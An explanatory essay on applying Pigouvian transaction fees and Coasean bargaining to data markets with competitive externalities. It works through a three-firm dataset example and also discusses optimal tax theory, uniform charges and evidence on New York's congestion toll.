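# Pigouvian taxes and transaction fees for externalities in markets for data and other non-rival goods

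## Externalities, goods that can be copied, and a three-firm example

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to other people. The British economist Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters this way. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (Hossain and Chen, 2023) applies the idea to data markets. A firm that buys a dataset can hurt competitors who had no part in the purchase, and the seller can copy the data for the next firm at almost no cost, so the harm can spread through a whole industry. The marketplace, rather than a government, would charge each buyer a fee based on the harm.

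Such marketplaces already exist, including Snowflake and AWS Data Exchange, which Hossain and Chen mention. On both, sellers post a price for each dataset, buyers choose what they want, and the platform collects a simple fee. Buyers usually get no promise of exclusive access to the data. The proposal would change what the platform's fee depends on.

### Harm that no price carries

An externality is a cost or benefit that one party's action imposes on others and that no price makes the party take into account. Pollution is the standard example. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) describes a polluter that weighs its own production costs against its own profit but ignores the neighbours' medical bills and the tourists who stay away. Because part of the cost falls on others, the polluter produces too much. Beneficial externalities have the opposite effect. A company that pays for research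 does too little of it because other companies use the resulting knowledge and the company collects only some of the gain.

The concept of an externality has never had very firm boundaries. Paul Samuelson apparently coined the noun in the 1950s, after the idea already existed, and as late as 1970 Kenneth Arrow could find no clear general definition in the literature, according to Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities*. The common definitions all involve a missing payment. A beekeeper's bees create an externality when they pollinate the neighbour's apple trees and the neighbour pays nothing. A baker's work also matters to other people, but it creates no externality because the customers pay for it. Laffont (2018) describes externalities as effects that "do not work through the price system".

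That last condition excludes losses that come through prices. The textbook chapter *Externalities* considers a fishery downstream of an oil refinery. If the refinery's waste kills fish, the refinery causes an externality. If the refinery cuts its output and boat fuel becomes more expensive, the fishery may lose just as much money, but the chapter does not count this loss because it comes through a price. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and set it aside because one side's loss is another side's gain. For example, when one more student becomes an economist instead of a lawyer, the pay of all economists falls slightly, and their employers save exactly what the economists lose.

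People also change what they buy when prices move, but Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain why the resulting loss is negligible in the simplest case. Suppose a bakery buys flour up to the point where the last sack is worth just what it costs. If the price rises a little, the bakery gives up that sack and loses next to nothing. It pays more for the sacks it still buys, and the miller receives the extra money. The argument requires a small price change, competitive firms and an economy with no other faults. Price effects do change the total where there is monopoly, or where buyers and sellers lack information, and Greenwald and Stiglitz think that practically every real economy has imperfect information and missing markets.

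By contrast, Holcombe and Sobel (2001), in *Public Policy Toward Pecuniary Externalities*, argue that markets need these price effects to work and that governments waste resources when they try to prevent them. The distinction matters for data because when a firm's rival buys a good dataset, much of the firm's loss is lost customers, and economists disagree about whether lost profits of that kind are real harm.

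### Efficiency as the largest sum

"Too much" pollution implies some right amount. The usual standard is Pareto efficiency, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Markets*, define as an outcome in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. On its own this is a weak test, and a great many outcomes pass it. It becomes much sharper if payoffs are amounts of money and money can change hands. Suppose another outcome has a larger total. Then the winners from a switch could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, so the original outcome was not efficient. Under those conditions efficiency means the largest sum of payoffs, and *Externalities* finds the efficient point in the same way, by adding up two consumers' utilities and maximising the total. (The sum does not depend on who gets what. An outcome that gives one firm everything can be efficient.)

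Welfare depends on whose payoffs it includes. Hossain and Chen add up the buyers' payoffs, which gives buyers' welfare. Total welfare also includes the payoffs of the seller and anyone else affected. The price of a dataset lowers buyers' welfare but cancels out of total welfare, because the seller receives what the buyer pays.

A commuting example from *Externalities* shows how far individual choices can fall short of the largest total benefit. The train always takes 40 minutes. Driving is faster on an empty road but slows with each additional car. People switch to driving until 40 percent of them drive, when driving also takes 40 minutes. Total time saved is greatest when only 20 percent drive. For illustration, suppose there are 100 commuters and the drive takes 20 minutes plus half a minute for each car on the road. With 20 drivers, the trip takes 30 minutes, so each driver saves 10 minutes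 and together they save 200. With 40 drivers, nobody saves any time. People keep switching because each new driver considers the minutes he or she gains and ignores the half-minute that every other driver loses.

### Dominant strategies and equilibrium

Predicting what buyers will do takes two ideas from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a participant whatever the others do. A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of definite choices from which no participant gains by deviating alone. ("Pure" means that nobody chooses by tossing a coin.)

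If every participant has a dominant strategy, those strategies together form a pure Nash equilibrium. A pure Nash equilibrium can also exist without dominant strategies. The commuters have no dominant strategy, because driving is better on an empty road and worse on a crowded one, but 40 drivers and 60 train passengers form a pure Nash equilibrium. A driver who switched to the train would still take 40 minutes, and a train passenger who switched to driving would take 40.5. Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium. Predictions based on dominant strategies are more reliable because a participant with a dominant strategy does not need to guess what others will do.

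The outcome need not be good. The same textbook chapter describes a rat race between two students whose teacher grades them against each other. The reward is worth 1, they split it if they work equally hard, and working hard reduces a student's payoff by 0.2. If both take it easy, each gets 0.5. If only one works hard, that student gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. If both work hard, each gets 0.3. Working hard is the dominant strategy because it pays 0.8 instead of 0.5 if the other student relaxes, and 0.3 instead of 0 if the other works hard. Both students therefore end up with 0.3 when they could have had 0.5. Promising each other to relax would not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise. Firms that buy data to get ahead of one another can end up in a similar position.

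### Rival goods, non-rival goods and data

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. *The economics of ownership, access and trade in digital data* (Duch-Brown, Martens and Mueller-Langer, 2017) illustrates this for material goods with a DVD, which two players cannot play at the same time. The film on the disc is non-rival, as are data, because any number of people can use them at once without leaving less for others.

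A good is excludable if its supplier can keep out people who have not paid. Excludability is separate from rivalry, so there are four kinds of good, depending on whether a good is rival and whether it is excludable.

| | The supplier can keep non-payers out | The supplier cannot keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A loaf of bread | Fish in a lake that anyone may fish |
| **Non-rival** | Licensed data; an encrypted television broadcast | Open data; an unencrypted broadcast |

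Helbling lists a sustainable stock of fish in the open sea among goods that are largely non-rival. That may be reasonable for the benefits of a healthy stock, but it is wrong for the catch, because a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others. The usual classification puts fisheries with the rival goods.

A broadcast appears twice in the table because encryption moves it from one cell to another without changing the programme. Data can move in the same way, and keeping them in the left-hand, excludable column takes continual effort. Duch-Brown and colleagues find most of the European Union's legal tools for this weak. The Database Directive of 1996 protects investment in compiling a database, but the European Court of Justice ruled that it does not protect investment in creating the data, which on their reading leaves out whatever sensors record. Most sellers rely on contracts.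 A contract can forbid the buyer to pass the data on, but it does not bind third parties, so if the data leak, the seller cannot use it to recover them from whoever now holds them, and the licensed dataset in effect becomes open.

It is easy to slide from "non-rival" to "harmless". A second copy of a dataset leaves the first one intact, down to the last byte, and the first owner may still be worse off, because the value of the data to a business can depend on who else has them. The effect can have either sign. Zhang and colleagues point out that co-workers on the same product benefit from one another's data, while competitors lose any advantage that the data gave them. Copying makes the harmful case worse, as Hossain and Chen stress. A baker who sells a loaf to one customer cannot sell it to the next, whereas a data seller can supply every firm in an industry, and each sale can hurt all the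 other firms. (What to charge for a copy that costs nothing to make is a further problem.)

### Two meanings of "transaction cost"

Hossain and Chen call the platform's charge a "transaction cost", but most economists would take that phrase to mean the costs that stand in the way of a deal: finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. The phrase has that meaning in the literature that followed Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that the people affected by an externality could sometimes settle it by bargaining. Helbling uses the clearer phrase "bargaining transaction costs".

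Here, *transaction fee* means the amount that a platform adds to a purchase or subtracts from it, and *bargaining costs* means the obstacles to bargaining that Coase described. A transaction fee can be negative, in which case the buyer receives money. It is unrelated to the fees that people pay to record transfers on a blockchain.

### Three firms and one dataset

Firms A, B and C compete with one another. A seller offers a dataset to anyone at a fixed price of 2 per copy. The dataset is worth a different amount to each firm, and a firm's net gain is that value minus the price, before any harm or fee.

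| Firm | Worth of the dataset | Price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Each purchase also costs each of the buyer's two rivals 3, whether or not that rival has bought the dataset itself. The harm is separate, meaning that a firm's loss depends only on what its rivals buy. Hossain and Chen give two examples. In the first, two competitors buy data to improve their predictive models, and each firm's success depends on how accurate its model is compared with the other's. In the second, one trading firm deals in shares and another in currencies. They have no use for the same data, but they recruit from the same pool of people and court the same investors, so a good purchase by one sets the other back regardless of what the other has bought. Two firms that hurt each other only when both hold the same customer data and chase the same customers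 would need a different model.

A firm's payoff follows the formula in Hossain and Chen:

payoff = net gain (or 0 if the firm does not buy) − 3 × (number of rivals that buy) − transaction fee

(Their own figures all lie between −1 and 1. Dividing every number in the example by 11 would bring it onto their scale without changing anyone's decision.) With no fee, the possible payoffs are these:

| | No rival buys | One rival buys | Both rivals buy |
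|---|---|---|---|
| A buys | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| A does not buy | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| B buys | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| B does not buy | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| C buys | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| C does not buy | 0 | −3 | −6 |

In every column, each firm does better by buying, and the difference is its net gain: 9 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C. The harm from rivals doesn't affect the comparison, because a firm suffers the same amount whether or not it buys. Buying is therefore the dominant strategy for all three. Hossain and Chen prove the general result for separate harm when buyers choose among many sellers: without a fee, a buyer's dominant strategy is to buy the set of datasets with the highest net gain, however much this harms everyone else.

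So all three firms buy, and this is the only pure Nash equilibrium. A ends up with 9 − 6 = 3, B with 5 − 6 = −1 and C with 2 − 6 = −4. C buys even though it ends up 4 below where it would be if nobody bought, because if it declined while A and B bought, it would still suffer the harm from both and end up at −6.

The buyers' total welfare is 3 − 1 − 4 = −2, excluding the 6 that the seller collects. The three purchases bring the firms gains of 16 after payment but cause them harm of 18.

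## Pigou's tax on the harm an activity causes

Each of the three firms does what is best for itself, and together they lose 2. Pigou's remedy for this is to change what each participant pays. In *The Economics of Welfare*, written before economists had the noun "externality", he compared two measures of what a little more investment yields: the private net product, which is the part that goes to the investor, and the social net product, which also includes what other people gain or lose. Business owners consider only the private net product. If the two are equal, self-interest moves resources to where they add most to national income. If they differ, Pigou thought "certain specific acts of interference" could increase national income.

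### Pigou's own argument

The two measures differ when someone serving a paying customer incidentally helps or harms third parties, and nobody can charge those who benefit or get compensation for those who are harmed. Factory smoke in a large town damages buildings and vegetables and makes people spend more on washing and artificial light. When a landowner preserves game, rabbits overrun the neighbour's land. Other activities benefit third parties. A lamp at a private front door also lights the street, and Pigou thought scientific research was the most important example.

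Pigou treated landlords and tenants separately because they can fix much of the harm between them by rewriting the lease. The victims of factory smoke have no contract with the factory to rewrite, though Ronald Coase later objected that they could sometimes negotiate one. The state can tax activities that do harm and pay bounties, or subsidies, for activities that do good. Some of Pigou's examples were already law. Nearly all countries had special taxes on alcohol, which adds to the cost of police and prisons, and British motorists paid a petrol duty and a licence tax that went towards the roads.

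In the same chapter, Pigou warned against counting the losses that a better production method causes to firms with older equipment. When electric lighting takes customers from the gasworks, the gasworks' loss is pecuniary, and Pigou called it a fallacy to treat it as a social cost. This makes the tax harder to apply to data, because rivals' losses from a data purchase may be of the same kind. The three-firm example assumes that each harm of 3 is a real loss.

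Pigou was also more cautious than his reputation suggests. In *Pigou's "Prima Facie Case"*, Medema (2006) compares the book with a lecture that Pigou published in 1935. In the lecture, Pigou said economists were good at working out the direction of a policy's effects but bad at working out their size, so prediction was at best "instructed guess-work". Medema argues that later economists turned Pigou's theory into a programme for government that Pigou never quite endorsed. They also supplied the mathematics. Pigou had argued in words that a tax could remove the divergence, but had not shown how large the tax should be.

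### The rule for any number of agents

Suppose there are n agents, and agent i chooses an amount xᵢ of some activity. Each agent has a payoff in money, uᵢ, which can depend on everybody's choices. A planner who wants the largest sum of payoffs maximises

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

At the best set of choices, which we can call x\*, a small change in xᵢ cannot increase W. This gives one condition for each agent:

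∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0.

The first term is the agent's own gain from doing slightly more. The sum is the effect on everyone else, and it is negative if the activity does harm. Agent i ignores the sum and continues until ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = 0, which is too far. If the agent has to pay a tax of tᵢ per unit, it stops where ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = tᵢ. This agrees with the planner's condition when

tᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ, with every term taken at x\*.

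The right tax on an agent is therefore the sum of the marginal harms to everyone else, evaluated at the optimum. If one more unit of smoke costs each of a thousand neighbours one cent, the tax is ten dollars per unit. If the effect on others is good, the tax is negative, which makes it a bounty. The tax payment does not appear in W because somebody receives what the agent pays. The derivation does not require the money to go to the victims, and paying them can create problems if the payment depends on what they do.

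The rule requires losses to be measured in a common unit. Kaplow (2006), in *Optimal Control of Externalities in the Presence of Income Taxation*, divides each person's loss of utility by the utility that person would get from an extra dollar, then adds up the results.

### Where to measure the harm

The words "at the optimum" are easy to overlook. Suppose a firm with no costs chooses a quantity q of some activity. Its marginal benefit is 12 − q, so the first units are worth about 12 each and the twelfth is worth nearly nothing. The marginal harm to others is q, so each unit does more harm than the one before. The total benefit is 12q − q²/2, the total harm is q²/2, and welfare is the difference, 12q − q².

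| Tax per unit | Quantity the firm chooses | Benefit before tax | Harm to others | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 67.5 | 40.5 | 27 |
| 6 | 6 | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| 9 | 3 | 31.5 | 4.5 | 27 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a tax, the firm chooses 12 units of the activity, and the total harm equals the total benefit. The optimum is 6 units, where marginal benefit and marginal harm are both 6, so the right tax is 6 per unit.

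An official who measures the harm before there is any tax will find a marginal harm of 12 at a quantity of 12. But a tax of 12 stops the activity altogether and leaves welfare at 0, the same as with no tax. The official needs to know what the marginal harm will be once the tax has taken effect, which nobody can observe yet. Moderate mistakes matter much less. A tax of 3 or 9 is off by half but still achieves three quarters of the possible gain.

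At a tax of 6, the firm pays 36 in total but causes only 18 of harm, because every unit is taxed at the marginal harm of the last one. The extra payment doesn't affect welfare, but it matters a good deal to the firm, which keeps 18 of its benefit of 54 after tax.

### A charge of 6 for the three firms

In the three-firm example, a purchase costs each of the buyer's two rivals 3, so the charge is 6. The harm from a purchase doesn't depend on how many firms buy, so the platform can measure it before or after the charge takes effect. Each firm still has a dominant strategy. Firm A's net gain before the charge is 9, so it still buys, while B's is 5 and C's is 2, so they stop buying.

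A now ends up with 9 − 6 = 3, while B and C each lose 3 because of A's purchase. That adds up to −3, which is lower than the −2 without any charge. The platform, however, has collected 6, and once we count that revenue, welfare is 3. This is the best possible result for the buyers as a group: the total is 0 if nobody buys, 2 if A and B buy, and −2 if all three do. (The sums leave out the seller. If copies cost nothing to make, the price of 2 is all mark-up, and counting it would make B's purchase worthwhile.)

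Who gains depends on what the platform does with the 6 it collects. If it refunds 2 to each firm regardless of what the firm does, A ends up with 5, and B and C with −1 each. Without the charge, A had 3, B had −1 and C had −4, so A and C are better off and B is unaffected.

### Charging by a schedule when benefits or harm are uncertain

The official in the continuous example had to know the firm's benefit as well as the harm, because the optimum depends on both. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that this difficulty arises because the tax rate per unit is fixed. The official could instead publish a schedule that sets the total tax equal to the total harm, q²/2. The marginal tax at each quantity then equals the marginal harm, and the firm, which knows its own benefit, chooses 6. It pays 18 in tax, compared with 36 under the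 fixed rate.

The schedule does better than a fixed tax or a legal cap when the official has misjudged the benefit. Suppose the marginal benefit turns out to be 18 − q instead of 12 − q. The optimum is then 9, with welfare of 81. Under a fixed tax of 6, the firm chooses 12 and welfare is 72. A cap of 6 also gives welfare of 72. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a fixed tax can be better or worse than a cap, depending on whether benefits or harm change faster with quantity. Here they change at the same rate, so the two do equally well. Under the schedule, the firm chooses 9 and welfare is 81.

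Kaplow and Shavell extend the argument to uncertain harm, where many economists had thought that a cap was safer. They propose a tax schedule equal to the expected harm. Suppose the marginal harm is equally likely to be half of q or one and a half times q. The expected marginal harm is q, so the schedule is the same as before and the firm again chooses 6. If the harm had been known in advance, the best quantity would have been 8 in the first case and 4.8 in the second. A benevolent dictator who knew the firm's benefit exactly, but only the same odds about the harm, would also order 6, so the schedule does as well as anyone could with that information. The proof assumes that the harm and the firm's costs of avoiding it are uncorrelated. Kaplow and Shavell find this plausible for pollution, since a chemical's effect on the human body has little to do with the price of filters.

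The argument is weaker when several firms jointly cause the harm. Each firm's correct tax then depends on what the others do, which the firm doesn't know when it decides. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to learn to predict their bills after a modest number of periods, much as they predict next week's input prices. That seems reasonable for a factory that pollutes every week, but a firm that buys a dataset once has less chance to learn.

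### Strong harm and several optima

The derivation found the point where a small change no longer helps. If there is only one such point, it is the best one. But *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* (Baumol and Oates, 2012) shows that a sufficiently strong harmful externality breaks the mathematical conditions that guarantee a single local optimum, so society may have to choose among several. The usual reason is that the harm can drive a victim out of business, after which more of the harmful activity does no further damage.

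For example, a factory has the same marginal benefit as before, 12 − q. A laundry next door earns 80 in clean air and loses 10 for each unit of smoke, until it closes at a quantity of 8. Without a tax, the factory chooses 12, the laundry closes, and the total is 72. The marginal harm at that point is 0 because the laundry has already closed, so a tax of 0 satisfies Pigou's rule. A tax of 10 also satisfies the rule, and the factory then chooses 2 and gets a benefit of 22, the laundry earns 60, and the total is 82. Between these two outcomes, at a quantity of 8, the total is only 64. An official who started without a tax and made small changes would see the total fall and would probably stop.

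Baumol and Oates stress that taxes cannot remove the second peak, since it comes from technology. But a schedule based on total harm would lead to the right choice here. The factory would owe 10 per unit up to a maximum of 80. Choosing 12 would leave it with 72 − 80 = −8, and choosing 2 would leave it with 22 − 20 = 2, so it would choose 2. The official would need to know what the laundry could earn in clean air, which may be hard to find out once the laundry has gone. This problem doesn't arise with the three firms, because a purchase changes their total by the buyer's net gain minus 6, whatever the other firms do. The official can therefore judge each purchase on its own, which wouldn't be possible if the harm from one purchase depended on another.

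### One tax for agents who do unequal harm

The formula gives each agent its own tax, but governments often have to charge everyone the same. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, works out the best uniform charge. If people's demand depends only on the price, this charge is an average of the harms they do, weighted by how much each person's demand responds to the price.

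Suppose a van trip does harm of 10 and a car trip does harm of 2. If raising the charge by 1 stops one van trip and three car trips, the best uniform charge is (1 × 10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4. Car drivers then pay more than the harm they cause, and van drivers pay less. If van drivers were more responsive, so that the same increase stopped three van trips and one car trip, the best charge would be 8.

A uniform charge can work much less well than one that matches the harm each person causes. Knittel and Sandler (2018) found in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* that even the best uniform petrol tax would remove less than a third of the welfare loss from car pollution, because cars differ in how much they pollute per litre and their owners differ in how they respond to prices.

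A uniform surcharge may not help if people respond to congestion as well as to price. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of lecture notes on Diamond's paper, gives a case in which two drivers harm each other but the best surcharge is zero. The first driver responds to the price. The second hates traffic and drives more when the first drives less. Struyven's equations imply that a small surcharge s reduces the first driver's trips by 0.5s, each of which would have harmed the second driver by 0.1. It also increases the second driver's trips by 0.15s, each of which harms the first driver by a third. The benefit and the damage are both 0.05s, so the surcharge achieves nothing. Separate charges for the two drivers would avoid this problem, if someone could work out and collect them.

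### Other taxes

Governments that apply Pigou's rule also levy taxes for revenue, such as income taxes, which discourage work. A tax on goods discourages work a little more because it reduces what an hour's pay can buy. Much of the modern literature therefore concludes that environmental taxes should be lower than the marginal harm.

Kaplow disagrees, because the government can change the income tax at the same time. It could set the tax on every good equal to its marginal harm, then adjust the income tax at each level of income so that anyone who works as much as before is exactly as well off as before. Nobody then has a reason to work more or less. People buy fewer harmful goods, and Kaplow shows that the government ends up with a surplus, which it can use to make everyone better off. The result assumes that, for a given after-tax income, people divide their spending among goods in the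 same way however much they work. Kaplow's main argument also assumes that the marginal harm of each good is constant.

Sempere (2000), in *Optimal Tax Rules, Pigou Taxation, and the "Double Dividend"*, reaches a much less favourable result. The sufficient conditions for the best tax to equal Pigou's include that consumers are identical and that a dollar is worth as much to the government as to a consumer. Sempere calls these conditions very restrictive. But the government in Sempere's model raises revenue by taxing goods and has no income tax to adjust, so the two results don't really contradict each other. For a platform that charges a few firms for datasets, the effect on how much people work is probably too small to matter.

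### New York's congestion toll

The largest recent test of a Pigouvian charge in the United States is a toll on traffic in Manhattan. Since 5 January 2025, most passenger vehicles entering at or below 60th Street have had to pay $9 a day in peak hours and $2.25 at other times. Unlike data, road space is rival, because a car takes up room that another car could use. The harm is also a physical delay rather than a competitor's advantage. The toll can show how people respond to a charge for harm, but it has no counterpart to a seller who can supply every firm with the same data.

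In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) measured how the toll changed driving speeds across the metropolitan area. They took speeds from anonymised Google Maps trips and used other large American cities to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll. Average speeds inside the zone were 11 percent higher than that estimate. The gain was 15 percent in the first four months and 10 percent afterwards, which Cook and colleagues think is consistent with some drivers coming back once they noticed the faster roads.

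Many people who didn't pay the toll also benefited. On roads where at least 80 percent of drivers were travelling through the zone, speeds rose by 6.4 percent, and trips entirely outside it became 0.4 to 1.9 percent faster. Cook and colleagues found little evidence of slowdowns, although critics had feared before the toll that traffic would move elsewhere. Untolled trips far outnumber tolled ones, so their small gains make up most of the overall benefit to drivers. This fits Pigou's reasoning, because a driver who stays at home saves time for people all along the route.

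Simpler speed measures give mixed results. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) notes that the city's yellow-taxi speed indicator fell while the state's before-and-after figures rose. Neither accounts for what would have happened without the toll, so the Google Maps study is the better guide.

Estimates of traffic volume differ even more. MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), from the transit agency that runs the toll, reports that traffic fell 11 percent in the first year. Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, estimates that traffic on streets inside the zone fell about 42 percent relative to Manhattan streets just north of it. The northern streets are a poor comparison group because the toll can change their traffic too, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with the agency's count.

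The evidence on air quality is conflicting. Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) reports that fine-particle pollution in the zone fell about 13 percent more than weather and regional trends would predict. Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on fine particles. Warren's *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds* (2026) quotes the city's health commissioner as saying that the toll had made no difference to air quality across the city. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* attributes about 14 percent of the city's fine-particle emissions to traffic. At that share, 11 percent less traffic would cut emissions by less than 2 percent. Traffic's share is presumably higher in the middle of Manhattan, but a 13 percent drop still looks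 too large for the toll alone to explain.

The toll raised more than $550 million in its first year, according to Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing with faster travel, cleaner air* (2026). Like the platform's 6, that money is a cost to those who pay it and a gain to its recipient, here the transit system.

New York's charge only roughly matches the harm a car causes. It is the same on a crowded Friday afternoon as on a quieter weekday morning, and it does not depend on how far a car drives inside the zone. Taxi passengers pay $0.75 a trip and ride-hailing passengers $1.50. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this puts most of the burden on private cars, which are a minority of the traffic there, and makes the toll less effective than it could be. Politics also affected the rate. The transit agency's board had approved $15, but the governor paused the programme and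 it restarted at $9.

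## Coase's alternative of bargaining over rights

Three firms in one industry could perhaps negotiate over who buys the dataset, whereas the drivers who enter Manhattan cannot negotiate over who stays at home. Firm A could pay B and C not to buy it, and no official would have to measure anything. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that economists who followed Pigou had overlooked such deals. The article became famous for its result about costless bargaining, although Coase cared more about what happens when bargaining is costly.

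### Harm in both directions

Coase argued that restraining a polluter harms the polluter. He therefore wanted to know whether the pollution or the restraint would do more serious harm, rather than how to restrain the polluter, which is the usual question.

One of his main examples is *Sturges v. Bridgman*, an English case from 1879. A London confectioner had used two large mortars in the same kitchen for decades. Then a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall, and the noise kept him from listening to his patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase argued that both men caused the problem, since the mortars would have disturbed nobody if the doctor had built his room elsewhere. The economic question was whether the mortars added more to the confectioner's income than they took from the doctor's. If they did, the confectioner could pay the doctor to put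 up with the noise, despite having lost the case. If they did not, the mortars would have stopped even if the confectioner had won, because the doctor could have paid him to stop.

The legal historian Simpson (1996), who read the affidavits in the case, doubts that Coase needed to stretch the idea of causing harm so far. Lawyers everywhere distinguish between harming someone and imposing a cost on them. Also, if everyone involved counts as a cause, there is no limit to the changes of behaviour a court might have to consider. Staying at home might be the cheapest way for women to avoid assault on the streets at night, and Simpson asks whether that should settle the matter. This seems a fair objection to using Coase's comparison to decide who is in the right, but the comparison still shows which outcome has the larger total. A's purchase costs its rivals 6 and preventing it would cost A 9,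 so the total is larger if A buys.

### The third steer

Coase's central example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. The crop sells for $1 a ton, and the damage grows with the herd.

| Steers in the herd | Total crop loss (tons) | Loss from the last steer (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |

A rancher with two steers is considering a third. If the law makes the rancher liable for the damage, adding the steer raises the yearly compensation from $3 to $6, so it costs the rancher $3 a year. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 a year to keep the herd at two, and a rancher who adds the steer gives up that money, so the steer still costs $3 a year.

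The farmer would pay at most $3 for the rancher to give up the third steer. The actual price depends on how well the two bargain, but the size of the herd does not. If the steer would earn the rancher $2, any payment between $2 and $3 leaves both better off, so the rancher gives it up. If it would earn $4, the farmer cannot offer enough, and the rancher keeps it.

Coase also checked whether the starting herd size matters. Suppose the rancher would keep four steers without a payment to keep fewer. The farmer could fence the land for $9 a year, so he would never pay the rancher more than that. Given that limit, he would pay up to $3 for a reduction to three steers and up to $6 for a reduction to two, again a difference of $3. A rancher might threaten to keep a larger herd to get a larger payment, but Coase treated such threats as preliminaries that do not affect the final size of the herd.

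The same reasoning works for the three firms if bargaining is free. The largest total is 3, which they reach when only A buys.

| Who holds the right | A possible deal | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any firm may buy | A pays B 3; B and C stay out | 6 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Rivals may block a purchase | A pays B and C 4 each for their consent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When any firm may buy, all three do so without a deal, which leaves A with 3, B with −1 and C with −4. When rivals may block a purchase, nobody buys without a deal, and everyone gets 0. In each case, the deal makes all three firms better off. The right affects who is richer, but only A buys in both cases.

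### Coase's argument and the "Coase theorem"

Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". If bargaining would cost more than the deal would gain, the parties make no deal and the right stays with whoever the law gave it to. A court that gives the right to the wrong party can then cause a lasting loss.

Coase listed other ways of dealing with the harm. One firm could buy the other and weigh both activities together, the government could regulate, or everyone could leave the problem alone. Each has costs, so he wanted economists to compare them case by case. He suspected that they overestimated the benefits of regulation, but thought it could well work better than bargaining where smoke affected many people.

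Simpson finds it odd that Coase did not count court rulings as government intervention, since a court must take a side whatever it decides. A data marketplace also takes a side, because a platform that lets anyone buy data has already given every firm the right to harm its rivals.

The phrase "Coase theorem" comes from a 1966 textbook by George Stigler. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), Stigler's version was that private and social costs are equal under perfect competition, and it did not mention bargaining costs. Coase had spent only 14 of his article's 44 pages on the bargaining result. Medema describes this result as a useful fiction, showing that in the frictionless world of economic theory at the time, Pigou's tax would be unnecessary because people would bargain their way to the best outcome.

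Economists have since produced dozens of versions of the Coase theorem, many of them inconsistent with one another. Medema separates two claims. The first is that rational people who can bargain for free will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right. The second is that they will reach the same outcome whoever holds it, which requires further assumptions about preferences and wealth. Firms that care only about money meet these assumptions fairly easily, but individuals may not, because people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it.

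*Information and the Coase Theorem* (Farrell 1987) notes that some economists draw large conclusions from the theorem about the proper role of government, while others consider it a tautology: people who negotiate efficiently get efficient outcomes. Farrell thinks the theorem matters only if efficient negotiation is likely.

### Bargaining over the dataset

Efficient negotiation among the three firms is harder than it appears from the table of deals. The first step is to consider what each firm would give up by staying out of the market and what its absence would be worth to its rivals.

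| Firm that stays out | Cost to that firm | Worth to each rival | Worth to both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Nobody should pay A to stay out, because its rivals would gain less than A would lose. B should stay out, but neither A nor C will pay for this alone, because B wants at least 5 and each of them gains only 3. They have to share the cost, and each has a reason to understate the harm.

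C is cheaper to persuade. Either A or B could pay C 2.5 not to buy and come out 0.5 ahead. But the firm that doesn't pay gains the full 3, so each would rather wait for the other to pay, and if both wait, C buys.

A could avoid some of this by offering one contract that takes effect only if both rivals sign. The first deal in the earlier table is such a contract. A gains 6 when both stay out, which is more than enough to pay B, and C gains 1 without any payment. Whether both would sign depends on what they expect to happen if they refuse.

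Even a signed contract does not bind the seller, who has lost two sales and can make another copy for almost nothing. Suppose a fourth firm, D, has the same net gain as B and does the same harm of 3 to each rival. Once D buys, A is left with 3, the same as with no deal. A could pay D to stay out too, but then the seller can look for a fifth firm.

Medema describes a long debate about entry by people who want to collect payments. The Coase theorem still holds if the group holding the right is closed. Anyone who wants to live beside an airport and collect payments for the noise has to buy land from a current owner, and the price of the land already reflects the payments. Buyers of a dataset are an open group, so paying firms not to buy could attract firms that have little use for the data and only want the payment.

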